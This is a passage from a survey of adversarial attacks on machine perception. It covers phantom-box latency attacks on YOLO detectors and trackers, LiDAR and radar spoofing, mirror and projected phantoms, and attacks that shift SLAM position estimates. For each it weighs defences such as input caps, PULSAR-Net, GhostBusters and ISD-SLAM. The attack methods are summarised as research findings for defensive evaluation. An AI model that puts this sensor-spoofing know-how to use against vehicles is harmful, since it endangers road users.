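In the video test, NMS normally took 3 of the 24.7 milliseconds per frame, or 12 per cent, and the attack made NMS 13.5 times slower. The formula gives an overall slowdown of 2.5 times, which matches the measured rise to 62.2 milliseconds. On that computer, frames would miss a 33-millisecond deadline if NMS became about 3.8 times slower.

Later papers reported larger effects. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to small computers of the kind built into cameras and robots. On one of these, an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small version of YOLOv5 took on average 13 times as long per image under attack (roughly 210 milliseconds instead of about 16), and another small version took 11 times as long (roughly 130 milliseconds instead of about 12). For the larger of the two models, over 90 per cent of the attacked images produced more than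 20,000 phantom boxes, close to the maximum the model can produce.

Groundswell, a more recent attack that Gu and colleagues review, places phantoms where they interfere least with real objects. Its most aggressive version raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. In the worst case, this would multiply the comparisons by about 36,000, but the total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop GPU. The detector found 18 per cent of the original objects. A version that preserved 64 per cent of the objects took 24 milliseconds, which would still meet a 33-millisecond deadline. As with Phantom Sponges, causing a serious delay makes the attack easy to notice.

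### Changing the model, the hardware or the images

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, asked whether these attacks would work in a realistic installation. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covers the four attacks whose code was public: Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload, and Beyond PhantomSponges, an enhanced version of the second. They tested 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three export formats, the file formats in which engineers install a trained model on a device. They concluded that the attacks do not cause the slowdowns their developers claimed and are, in their current form, "just fantasy". Gu and colleagues summarise the detailed results:

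| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| YOLO version or model size | None of the four attacks still worked |
| Image dataset | The universal patterns (Phantom Sponges and its enhanced version) failed, even between two driving datasets |
| Export format | The attacks still worked |
| Compression of the model to 8-bit numbers | Overload still worked |
| Hardware, with NMS on a GPU | Too few boxes to exceed a limit of 100–500 ms |
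| Hardware, with NMS on an ordinary processor | Up to 2 seconds with YOLOv5, under 500 ms with YOLOv8 |

This failure to carry over to other models matches an earlier finding by Shapira and colleagues, whose pattern for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. With the pattern applied, those models produced only five to ten candidate boxes per image and missed most of the real objects. When Shapira and colleagues computed one pattern against all three versions together, it produced more than 11,000 boxes on each. An attacker who can list the likely models may therefore not need to know which one the target runs.

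The two studies' results on transfer between datasets are harder to reconcile. Shapira and colleagues used a pattern computed from one collection of driving images to slow the processing of video from another, but Monteuuis and colleagues found that such patterns failed between two driving datasets. The pattern in the video test may have carried over because it was the strongest one, computed without trying to preserve the detection of real objects.

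Monteuuis and colleagues got their hardware results by timing NMS on artificial sets of boxes and then checking whether the models could produce enough boxes to exceed the limit. They did not run each attack on each device. Newer models produce fewer candidate boxes (about 8,000 for YOLOv8 against 25,000 for YOLOv5), so the worst case has become milder with each release.

Their limit of 100 milliseconds per frame is also much more lenient than a 33-millisecond deadline. A system slowed by an attack from 40 frames a second to 16 misses most of its frame deadlines, but at 62 milliseconds per frame it is still well within their limit. An airfield camera could probably tolerate that delay, while a car at motorway speed can tolerate less. The limit does not settle every disagreement, because the roughly 210 milliseconds in *Overload* would exceed it. Gu and colleagues point out that the original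 papers left out several settings that strongly affect the result, including the confidence threshold and the version of NMS, so it is difficult to tell who is right about a given device.

### What the attacker needs

Nearly all these attacks are white-box. One exception, *Steal Now and Attack Later*, assembles false objects from reusable pieces that the attacker collects in advance. Gu and colleagues report that it produced false objects in several common detectors and in Google's commercial image-recognition service for less than a dollar per image, but they did not measure processing time on a real device.

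The attacker must also change the pixels between the camera and the detector, for example by taking over the camera's driver software or its network connection. Someone with that much control could blank the picture or delay it instead. A computed pattern is worth the extra work only if the owner doesn't notice it, and the patterns that cause the longest delays remove most of the real objects from the output. This considerably weakens the case for these digital attacks, except against a system that no person watches.

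An attacker who could alter the physical scene would not need to break into the camera. Gu and colleagues describe two attacks, DetStorm and SlowPerception, that project light patterns in front of the camera. DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506 per cent on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. SlowPerception caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and a simulated car under this attack crashed in 97 per cent of runs. These delays are far longer than those of the digital attacks, but neither result comes from a car on a road. Monteuuis and colleagues did not test DetStorm because its code was not public, but they argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges. Groundswell's developers propose a sticker on the lens or a projection on a surface ahead of the vehicle, but they evaluated only digital images. Attackers can also inject false returns into LiDAR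 and radar without having to exploit a flaw in an image model.

### Defending NMS

The most direct defence is to cap the number of boxes that enter NMS. Keeping only the 1,000 most confident candidates reduces the worst case from 184 million comparisons to about 500,000. The Ultralytics software that runs many YOLO models already has such a cap, but the default setting has no effect because its limit of 30,000 is higher than the number of candidates that either YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce.

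Monteuuis and colleagues tested a different cap, on the number of detections that leave NMS. Under the four attacks, lowering it from 300 to 10 reduced the output from 152–300 boxes per image to 6–8. The cap protects whatever receives the detections, but it applies only after NMS has made its comparisons, so this result does not show that NMS ran any faster. At the airfield post, even one frame with 152 phantom boxes would take the reviewer more than an hour if each box raised an alarm. But a limit of 10 would also discard real objects in a busy street, and the researchers chose it to suit photographs that contain few objects. Gu and colleagues found no published measurement of how NMS time under attack varies with a cap on its input, although this would be a simple experiment.

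Another approach is to remove the pattern before the detector processes the image. In the EVADE tests, cleaning images with a generative model brought the output back to four or five boxes on all three of the YOLO models that Gu and colleagues list. JPEG compression, which many cameras apply anyway, worked nearly as well on one model, except against Overload, which still left 55 boxes. It was less consistent on others. Beyond PhantomSponges reports that resizing the image cut NMS time by 90 per cent on one attacked model. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the cleaning step. In related experiments on a system that sends doubtful images to a remote server, attackers who allowed for the cleaning defeated all twelve simple methods tested, including JPEG compression.

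Adversarial training changes the detector itself by including attacked images in its training data. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that phantoms tend to arise in the background of an image, where the model relies on features that small changes easily disturb. Its method focuses training on the background and sets a limit on the number of boxes based on the hardware's speed. On a Jetson Orin NX, another small computer, a detector trained this way ran at 43 frames a second under attack, compared with 13 for an undefended one. The defence does not enforce the limit, so a new attack could still exceed it.

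A timing monitor stops the computation when a frame takes too long. This keeps the system on schedule, but the frame produces partial results or none. Shapira and colleagues object that interrupting the detector every few frames achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor is more useful as an alarm, since a sudden rise in processing time or in the number of boxes is easy to measure, and the owner could respond by slowing the vehicle or switching to another sensor. If NMS always took the same time, an attacker could not slow it down, but every frame would take as long as the worst case the designers allow for.

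### Detectors without NMS

Several newer detectors do not use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give each object a single box, and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, produces exactly 300 predictions per image, each meant for a different object. These detectors do the same amount of computation for every image, so phantom objects cannot slow them down.

However, many systems pass the detections to a tracker, and its workload still grows with the number of detections. To match new detections to existing tracks, a typical tracker fills in a table with one entry for every pair, then searches for the best overall assignment. With T tracks and D detections, the table has T × D entries, and the search time can grow with the cube of the larger number. Phantom tracks left over from earlier frames increase T.

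SlowTrack attacks trackers behind detectors that do use NMS. Its developers reported that it slowed the tracker by an average factor of 454 and the whole pipeline by a factor of 28, which implies that the tracker normally took only about 6 per cent of the pipeline's time. In their driving simulator, the car crashed in about 95 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. In a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a faster device in the same family, SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from 20 to nearly 1,700 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, a 43-fold slowdown. Tracking accuracy in the same test fell from 57 to 1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so this attack is not hard to notice either.

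In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens behind detectors without NMS. TrackFlood is also a white-box attack that needs access to the pixels. Its pattern is designed to raise as many predictions as possible over the confidence threshold and to spread them across the image. Phantoms close together may merge into one track, so spreading them out gives the tracker more tracks to update. For most of the tests, the researchers computed one fixed pattern per detector from KITTI, a public collection of driving video, and applied it to 593 frames they had set aside.

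They limited how far the pattern could change each pixel. The main limit was 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values, a change they describe as imperceptible. They also ran a stress test at 32/255, an eighth of the full range. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1 per cent of normal throughout. The table gives the slowdown of the whole pipeline and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline for two common trackers.

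| Detector | Tracker | At 8/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47×, none missed | 6.90×, 62% missed |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11×, none missed | 13.54×, all missed |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18×, none missed | 3.10×, none missed |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37×, none missed | 5.09×, 72% missed |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09×, none missed | 1.90×, 26% missed |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11×, none missed | 2.19×, 78% missed |

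At the lower limit, the attack worked but did little harm. YOLOv10 with ByteTrack still processed 99 per cent of frames within about 10 milliseconds, well within the time available. At the higher limit, the same detector reported 238 objects per frame, up from about six, and the slower tracker could not keep up. YOLO26 levelled off at just under 100 objects per frame, so doubling the limit from 16/255 to 32/255 hardly slowed it further.

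The paper also tested BoT-SORT, a tracker that first corrects for camera movement. With that correction on, BoT-SORT missed 12 per cent of deadlines at 8/255 with YOLOv10, but it also missed 7 per cent at 4/255, where the attack slowed it by only 1 per cent. Most of those misses therefore had little to do with the attack. The correction takes the same time however many objects there are, so it reduces the attack's percentage slowdown but leaves less time before the deadline.

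The overload was worse in crowded scenes. RT-DETR normally reported about 23 objects per frame in these videos, and in one run the attack at 8/255 raised this to 65. The tracker then took 2.2 times as long, but the whole pipeline took only 1.2 times as long because the detector accounts for most of the running time. The detector's fixed set of 300 predictions limits the number of false objects, though 300 is still far more than a street normally contains.

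These results probably overstate the danger in one respect, because many of the phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables, which a driving system could discard before tracking. The researchers did not test an attack restricted to cars and pedestrians. The results probably understate the danger in another respect, because the researchers ran the detector and the tracker one after the other, while many real systems run them at the same time on successive frames. In those systems, the tracker's delay does not affect the frame rate until the tracker becomes the slowest stage. After that, the frame rate falls almost as fast as the tracker slows.

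### Bounded admission before the tracker

Caps on non-maximum suppression (NMS) can't help a detector that doesn't use NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues put the cap between the detector and the tracker, and let through only the K most confident detections in each frame. They also tried a regional cap, which divides the image into a grid and admits at most three detections from each cell, so that phantoms scattered across the image can't fill the whole quota. To measure how much the caps affect normal operation, they calculated the share of detections that remain after capping in frames without an attack.

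| Detector | Cap | Normal detections admitted | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| RT-DETR | 3 per cell | 33% | 1.04× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 100% | 1.16× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |
| YOLO26 | 3 per cell | 88% | 1.09× |

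The caps that preserve nearly all detections barely reduce the slowdown, and those that nearly eliminate it discard between a third and more than half of the detections. For RT-DETR, the strictest overall cap shortens processing by less than two milliseconds per frame and loses 58 per cent of the detector's normal detections. That small gain does not justify the loss, especially as the attack at this strength caused no missed deadlines with ByteTrack, the tracker in these tests. The paper did not test the caps at an attack strength of 32/255, where they would be most useful. A cap of 40 would have cut YOLOv10's 238 objects by more than 80 per cent while admitting nearly everything in most ordinary frames, so a loose cap may be worth having despite its small effect in these tests.

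The measured loss is a count of detections, some of which were false to begin with, and it gives a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian in the road. It was also measured on frames without phantoms. During an attack, phantoms compete with real objects for the same places, so the loss of real objects could be larger.

A cap on each frame does not limit how many tracks build up over time. If ten new phantoms enter each frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, it may hold about 300. TrackShield, a defence from the same research group, therefore works inside the tracker. It limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step and monitors the counts for sudden rises. When a count jumps, it restricts new tracks and deletes tracks that are probably phantoms. Against SlowTrack, the limits alone cut the tracking time from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds, and the full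 system cut it to 6.3. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

TrackShield does not restore accurate tracking during an attack, and its most aggressive setting reduced accuracy from 57 to 15 even when there was no attack. It also failed to help a tracker that compares the appearance of every detection before matching begins, because that comparison took nearly all of the 10.9 seconds per frame. A cap applied before the tracker would cover this step, so the two defences complement each other. Gu is the first author of the survey and of both TrackFlood and TrackShield, so bounded admission in trackers has yet to be tested independently.

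None of these tests involved an attacker who had adapted to the cap. As at the airfield post, the cap discards real objects only if phantoms outscore them. The Phantom Sponges loss stops rewarding a candidate once it passes the threshold, which tends to leave phantoms with low scores. Suppose a frame contains eight real objects with scores between 0.4 and 0.9, the cap is 10, and the phantoms all score about 0.3. The cap admits all eight real objects and only two phantoms. An attacker who knows the cap needs far fewer phantoms, but with higher scores. Ten phantoms that score above 0.9 would fill the cap, so the tracker would finish on time but receive no real objects.

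Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that their cap limits the workload but does not protect the accuracy of the result. It is an open question how hard it would be to give a few phantoms very high scores with an imperceptible pattern. The regional cap would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to outscore the real objects in each cell separately. Designers could also exempt pedestrians from the cap, but an attacker who can choose the phantoms' class could then make them all pedestrians.

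## Experiments on cameras, LiDAR and radar: false objects injected into the sensor

An attacker can feed false data to a LiDAR or radar from the roadside, whereas most digital image attacks require control over the pixels. Both sensors send out a signal, laser light for LiDAR and radio waves for radar, and time its return. Another transmitter can imitate that return. Most of the experiments concern self-driving cars, where a single false vehicle in the lane may cause an emergency stop.

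### How a false signal becomes a distance

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse in a known direction and records when the reflection arrives. The light travels to the object and back, so:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a LiDAR pulse reflected from a car 20 metres away returns after about 133 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats this measurement in thousands of directions. The resulting positions form a point cloud, in which a detector looks for vehicles and pedestrians.

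A LiDAR's receiver responds to any light of the right wavelength. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor records all the light that arrives during a measurement, finds a peak in it and normally discards the rest. If the highest peak comes from an attacker's laser, the sensor calculates a distance from that pulse. A pulse that arrives 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires creates a false point at 20 metres, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. The attacker therefore needs to know when the LiDAR fires in each direction, which is easy to predict if the pattern never changes.

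Most car radars transmit a continuous signal whose frequency rises steadily in repeated sweeps. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has risen, and the gap between the two frequencies is proportional to the delay and therefore to the object's distance. The radar also measures the object's speed from small changes in the echo between sweeps. A false signal with the same sweep and a suitable delay produces the same frequency gap as a real object.

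To make a car brake for an object that isn't there, an attacker has to arrange false points in a plausible shape at a chosen place, because a detector won't mistake a few stray points for a vehicle. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, simulated random distance errors of up to 10 centimetres in KITTI driving data, and the five detectors they tested kept at least 92 per cent of their normal accuracy. Large numbers of random false points can do a different kind of damage by replacing the reflections from real objects.

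### From a few false points to sixteen thousand

Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made a detector report a nonexistent vehicle. Their laser could inject only a small number of points, too few to look like a car, so they used knowledge of the detector to compute an arrangement that it would detect as a vehicle. The attack was therefore partly a synthetic signature and partly an adversarial perturbation.

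Later attackers needed less knowledge of the model because they could inject more points. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, cites a 2020 attack that used 140 points and a later one, PLA-LiDAR, that injected 4,200. PLA-LiDAR caused false detections in 51 to 98 per cent of cases on two early detectors.

The 2020 attack could succeed with so few points because real vehicles also produce few points when they are far away or mostly hidden. A detector that has learned to recognise these sparse vehicles may also accept a sparse cluster a few metres ahead on open road, where a real car would return many more points. CARLO, a defence from the same research, checks how many laser beams pass through the space a detected car supposedly occupies and hit the road or a wall behind it. A solid car would block most of them, so if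 many get through, the car is probably false.

This check works even if the attacker knows about it, because a sparse phantom cannot block the beams the attacker leaves alone. It weakens as the attacker injects more points, because each false point replaces the reflection that would have shown the beam passing through. A phantom as dense as a real object would pass. A real object with holes in it, such as a trailer frame, could fail.

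Jin and colleagues injected the largest number of points, using radio interference instead of a laser. Their transmitter induced false signals in the LiDAR's receiving circuit and produced over 16,000 false points on the VLP-16, a widely used model from 2016. Laser attacks on the same model at the same rotation speed had produced fewer than 3,000. Rotation speed affects how many points the sensor records in each turn, which may be why Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 4,200 for a laser attack.

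The 16,000 points formed a wall around the sensor. Radio interference affected almost the full circle, whereas a laser affects less than 35 degrees. A wall is a single false obstacle, so it would not fill an operator's queue as 16,000 phantom boxes would. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues injected points in the shape of a pedestrian into two LiDAR models, which shows that they could control the position of the points as well as the number. They measured how many points they could inject and how well they could control the shape, but not how often a detector reported a person.

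The main limitation is range, which Jin and colleagues put at about 4 metres for their attacks, compared with more than 30 for lasers. Their tests on a moving vehicle were run at under 10 kilometres an hour and involved hiding a real car, which is easier than creating a false one because the attacker only has to make the reflections disappear. They propose metal shielding, filters and interference-cancelling circuits as defences, all of which would make a LiDAR more expensive.

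### Random timing and coded pulses

Newer LiDARs have two features that make it harder to put a false point in a chosen place. Manufacturers introduced them mainly to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other. One is random timing, which varies when the sensor fires. If the firing time shifts unpredictably by up to 100 nanoseconds, an attacker who relies on the usual schedule will misplace each point by a different distance, up to 15 metres, so the points meant to form a fake car will be scattered. The other is pulse fingerprinting, in which the LiDAR sends a recognisable pattern of pulses and rejects returns that do not match it.

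*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, compares nine LiDAR models. None of the three older models randomises its timing, but five of the six newer ones do. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on older and newer LiDARs, in which features such as random timing impeded attacks that depend on a chosen pattern. The 16,000-point record described above is for a model without random timing.

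Two groups that cite this line of work seem to disagree about how much protection it offers. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, describe random pulses as an effective defence against injected points. Yoshida and colleagues say that neither random timing nor fingerprinting is enough to prevent serious consequences. Both can be right because they describe different attacks. An attacker who wants to inject a false car must know when the LiDAR will fire, but one who wants to blind the sensor can send pulses so rapidly that some arrive during every measurement. The detector then finds almost nothing in the noise, and the vehicle misses real objects.

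Challenge-response is another way to check the origin of a signal. In PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015 for sensors that send out a signal, the sensor occasionally stops transmitting at a random moment and listens. Anything it receives during that time must come from another source. An attacker who knew about the check would try to stop transmitting as soon as the sensor went silent, so the sensor has to measure before the attacker can react. The sensor also loses a measurement with each check, and the check can detect an attack but can't show the car what is on the road.

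### Recovering the real reflections

Yoshida and colleagues tried to recover the information hidden by jamming from the part of the signal that a LiDAR normally discards. During jamming, the real reflection still reaches the receiver, but as one small peak among many larger ones. Their neural network, PULSAR-Net, separates the two by using the fact that modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions. The real reflections differ because the beams hit different objects or different parts of an object. The attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so the same false pulses reach every receiver at the same time. PULSAR-Net detects and removes this shared pattern, then takes the highest remaining peak in each direction.

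The researchers trained PULSAR-Net on simulated jamming added to KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving data. Without a defence, about 3 per cent of the points in the attacked area were within half a metre of their correct distance. With five lasers firing together, PULSAR-Net raised this to 86 per cent on nuScenes and 90 per cent on KITTI. Subtracting the average of the five signals recovered 38 per cent on nuScenes and 30 per cent on KITTI.

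The share of correct points can be misleading. When PULSAR-Net had only one laser's signal at a time, it still recovered 68 per cent of the points on nuScenes, but the remaining wrong points cut an object detector's score from 70 out of 100 without an attack to less than 1.

The team also installed the software with a LiDAR they had developed with a major manufacturer and attacked it with a real jamming laser. The table gives the detection scores.

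| Detector | Parked, no attack | Parked, jammed | Parked, jammed, with PULSAR-Net | Driving, jammed | Driving, jammed, with PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 49.7 | 0.1 | 49.8 | 0.7 | 50.7 |
| CenterPoint | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.2 | 63.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 44.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 53.8 |

When the LiDAR was stationary, the system with the best detector recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles that jamming had erased. It recovered 73 per cent when the LiDAR was moving at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The team gave no score for driving without an attack because it could not reliably repeat the same drive.

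PULSAR-Net may create phantom objects if it leaves false pulses behind. The detection scores include some of this effect, but Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse false positives in driving. They recommend running the software only after a separate monitor has detected jamming, and cite one monitor that detected at least 90 per cent of attacks at cruising speed. The road test used a known attack that had not been adapted to defeat PULSAR-Net. The researchers varied the timing and strength of the simulated pulses in training, so irregular pulses alone should not defeat it. An informed attacker would have to send different pulses to receivers that sit millimetres apart inside a moving sensor, which the researchers consider impractical from a distance.

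### False objects from mirrors

A mirror needs no transmitter. When a laser beam hits it, the beam bounces to some other surface, returns to the mirror and travels back to the LiDAR. The sensor assumes that the light went in a straight line, so it reports an object behind the mirror at a distance of:

distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the other surface

If a mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR and reflects a wall 7 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports an object 12 metres away in the mirror's direction. This attack lies between a decoy and a synthetic signature, since the attacker puts a physical object in the scene but the false object appears elsewhere. Random timing and coded pulses do not help, because the reflected light is the LiDAR's own. Pausing the pulses would not expose the mirror either, because it would have no LiDAR light to reflect.

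In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to create false objects in the readings of a car's roof-mounted LiDAR. The car ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They placed panels of mirror tiles at the side of a junction. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object with low confidence. With four it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six a car with 74 per cent confidence. When Autoware drove towards the six tiles at 8 kilometres an hour, it stopped for the false object in every successful attack, in some positions before the turn and in others abruptly in the middle of it.

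These tests show the whole sequence from false points to a braking decision on a real vehicle, which few of the other experiments do. The tests took place in one car park in dry weather, at a speed where a sudden stop is more a nuisance than a danger. In a simulation at over 25 kilometres an hour, the car braked for the false object and was hit by the car behind. The collision depended on how the simulated following car reacted, so it does not show how often a real driver would crash.

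Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera. It showed that the spot where the LiDAR reported a car was the same temperature as the surrounding ground, as expected if no car was there. They give no detection or false-alarm rates. A car parked overnight may be nearly as cold as the road, so ignoring every object without a heat signature would be dangerous. They also propose examining how strong and sharp each reflection is, because a smooth mirror returns light differently from cloth, paint or concrete, but they have not built this.

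### Accurate detectors can be easier to deceive

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark measures how often modern detectors accept a false vehicle once its points are in the LiDAR data. The researchers took recorded drives from Waymo's public collection and added points from real cars recorded elsewhere in the same collection. Their software removed false points that a nearer object would have hidden and real points that the false vehicle would have hidden. Each attack lasted 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. The false vehicle either kept a fixed distance from the moving car that carried the sensor or stood still on the road as that car approached.

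An attack counted as successful if the detector drew a box that closely matched the phantom (an IoU of at least 0.7). The table covers six of the nine detectors, with phantoms at a fixed place on the road.

| Detector | Data used | Normal accuracy | Success with 100–200 points | Success with 500–1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 16% | 32% |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 14% | 33% |
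| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 20% | 37% |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 18% | 37% |
| MSF | 8 scans | 74.4 | 23% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 21% | 50% |

The success rates would probably be higher under a looser test, since an inaccurately placed box in the lane could still make a car brake. The attack barely lowers the usual accuracy score. For the 8-scan MSF detector, the score fell from 74.4 to 74.1 during an attack in which more than half of the phantoms succeeded, because one false vehicle is a small error in a scene full of correctly detected ones.

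Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher normal accuracy are more vulnerable to false objects, though less vulnerable to attacks that remove points. Accuracy alone does not explain the results in the table, because DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF but accepted far fewer phantoms. The clearest difference between them is that MSF combines several scans. CenterPoint shows the same effect more directly, accepting 45 per cent of the dense phantoms when it used four scans and 32 per cent when it used one.

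These detectors use earlier scans mainly to refine what they find in the latest one, so a longer memory does little to help them reject a false car that suddenly appears 20 metres ahead. In a removal test, the attack hid the target about 90 per cent of the time when all four of CenterPoint's scans were corrupted, but only about 15 per cent of the time when the latest scan was clean and the other three were still corrupted.

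A check on motion over time would have to test whether each new object could have reached its position. At ten scans a second, a car moving at 15 metres a second covers 1.5 metres between scans, so it should have been visible nearby in the previous scan unless something was hiding it. The check would raise false alarms when cars emerged from behind lorries, and an attacker who knew about it could make the phantom approach gradually. The phantoms at a fixed place on the road already behave like parked cars, and most detectors accepted them more often than phantoms that moved with the vehicle.

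The researchers suspect that a common training method contributes to the problem. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy the points of cars from one scene and paste them into another, often without regard for what would be visible there. The attacker inserts false cars in much the same way. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The team added a memory at the start of one detector, PHiM, to compare each scan with a prediction based on earlier scans. This helped against removal attacks, but in five of six tests the detector accepted more false vehicles than before. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation more directly.

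Phantoms can also receive high scores. For most detectors and attack settings, at least a fifth of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7. The experiments on trackers did not settle whether an attacker could make a few phantoms outscore real objects and so use up the limited number of admissions. With LiDAR, some phantoms would probably outscore real objects.

The benchmark is entirely simulated and assumes that the attacker can place false points where the attack requires them. A laser attack may be unable to do this against a LiDAR with random timing.

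### False walls that shift a vehicle's position

Injected points can also cause a vehicle to miscalculate its position. Many robots and some self-driving cars use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software that compares each LiDAR scan with earlier ones to work out how far the vehicle has moved. If the wall ahead is a metre closer than before, the vehicle has probably advanced by a metre. A false wall that moves can therefore make the software report movement that did not happen.

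Nagata and colleagues designed such an attack for streets and buildings, where many real surfaces usually keep the calculation accurate. They simulated an attacker at 100 places along each of three routes and tested three SLAM programs. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. They cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. A stationary false wall succeeded in 23 per cent of cases, and their moving, specially shaped wall in 87 per cent.

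They also attacked a real LiDAR indoors, again the VLP-16, with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent for all three programs. This figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recorded dataset with different random starting values, so it reflects the software more than how reliably an attacker could hit the sensor.

No detector has to report a false object for this attack to work, so a filter for phantom cars would not stop it. Nagata and colleagues instead compare the LiDAR's estimate with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle, and with the movement of its wheels. Injected light does not affect these. Their defence, ISD-SLAM, adds up the disagreement in direction and in speed:

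disagreement = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

If the total exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position and navigates from its inertial sensors until the attack ends. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold on one simulated route and tested them on others. The defence detected 97 per cent of the attacks, with a precision of 96 per cent.

That precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test data were under attack, the false-positive rate would be about 4 per cent. At that rate, if one moment in 10,000 were under attack, only about 0.2 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Unnecessary alarms are harmful here because inertial navigation becomes less accurate the longer it runs.

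The simulated attacker did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could move the false wall slowly enough to keep the disagreement below the threshold. The vehicle would drift more slowly, but at 10 centimetres a second it would still drift 3 metres in half a minute. Whether the threshold is high enough to allow this depends on how noisy the vehicle's own sensors are.

### Projected phantoms and false radar echoes

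An attacker has to show a camera an image of the false object, because cameras do not time a returned signal. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected a pedestrian onto the road and briefly inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. Commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to these images as if they were real objects, although some appeared for only a fraction of a second. This attack needs only a single image, whereas DetStorm and SlowPerception, the projection attacks that cause long delays, need large numbers of false objects. It does not need a weakness in one particular model, because a person would also recognise the image as a pedestrian or a sign.

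GhostBusters, a defence against projected images, checks each detected object with four small neural networks. The first checks the light, because a projection can be unusually bright. The second checks the surface, because the texture of the road or wall may show through the image. The third checks the context, such as whether a road sign is where a sign would normally be. The fourth estimates depth from how the object moves in the image as the car approaches, because a flat picture of a pedestrian moves with the surface behind it. A fifth network combines their results.

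An attacker can fake some of these clues by adjusting the brightness or choosing a more suitable place, but cannot give depth to a picture on a flat wall. The depth check is less useful for road signs, because real ones are flat too. A phantom sign on a billboard differs from a real sign mainly in its surroundings.

Militaries have long used false radar targets, but modern car radars are harder to deceive this way because each model uses its own pattern of sweeps. In *MadRadar* (2024), Hunt and colleagues described an attack that does not require knowing the radar's settings in advance. It measures the victim's signal, then uses the result to add false objects, hide real ones or change their apparent position. If the radar changed its sweep unpredictably, the attacker would have to measure it again each time, as with random timing in LiDAR.

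Radar also measures speed directly, which most LiDARs cannot do, so it can check whether an object's speed matches its change in distance. If the distance falls by 1 metre in a tenth of a second, the measured speed should be about 10 metres a second. A crude false echo may have the right distance but the wrong speed, though an attacker who knows about the check can try to match both. Direction is another clue, particularly against flooding. False echoes from one transmitter ordinarily arrive from the same direction, so 20 false cars would appear in a line behind it. The attacker would need several transmitters, or much finer control over the signal, to spread them across the road.

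### When a second sensor helps

In theory, a second sensor helps only if the false object does not imitate the signal for that sensor too. An injected laser pulse does not appear in a camera image, and a projected pedestrian does not return a radar echo. Guesmi and Shafique write that sensor fusion usually relies on the assumption that at least one sensor will provide reliable information in most conditions. The software must also determine which sensor is reliable.

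LoGoNet, the only detector in the benchmark that combined LiDAR with camera images, accepted 37 per cent of the dense phantoms on the road, slightly more than two LiDAR-only detectors with similar accuracy. It did so even though the images showed no vehicle matching the injected points. A network trained to combine sensors for the best accuracy on ordinary data gets little training in handling deliberate contradictions between them, because ordinary data contains so few.

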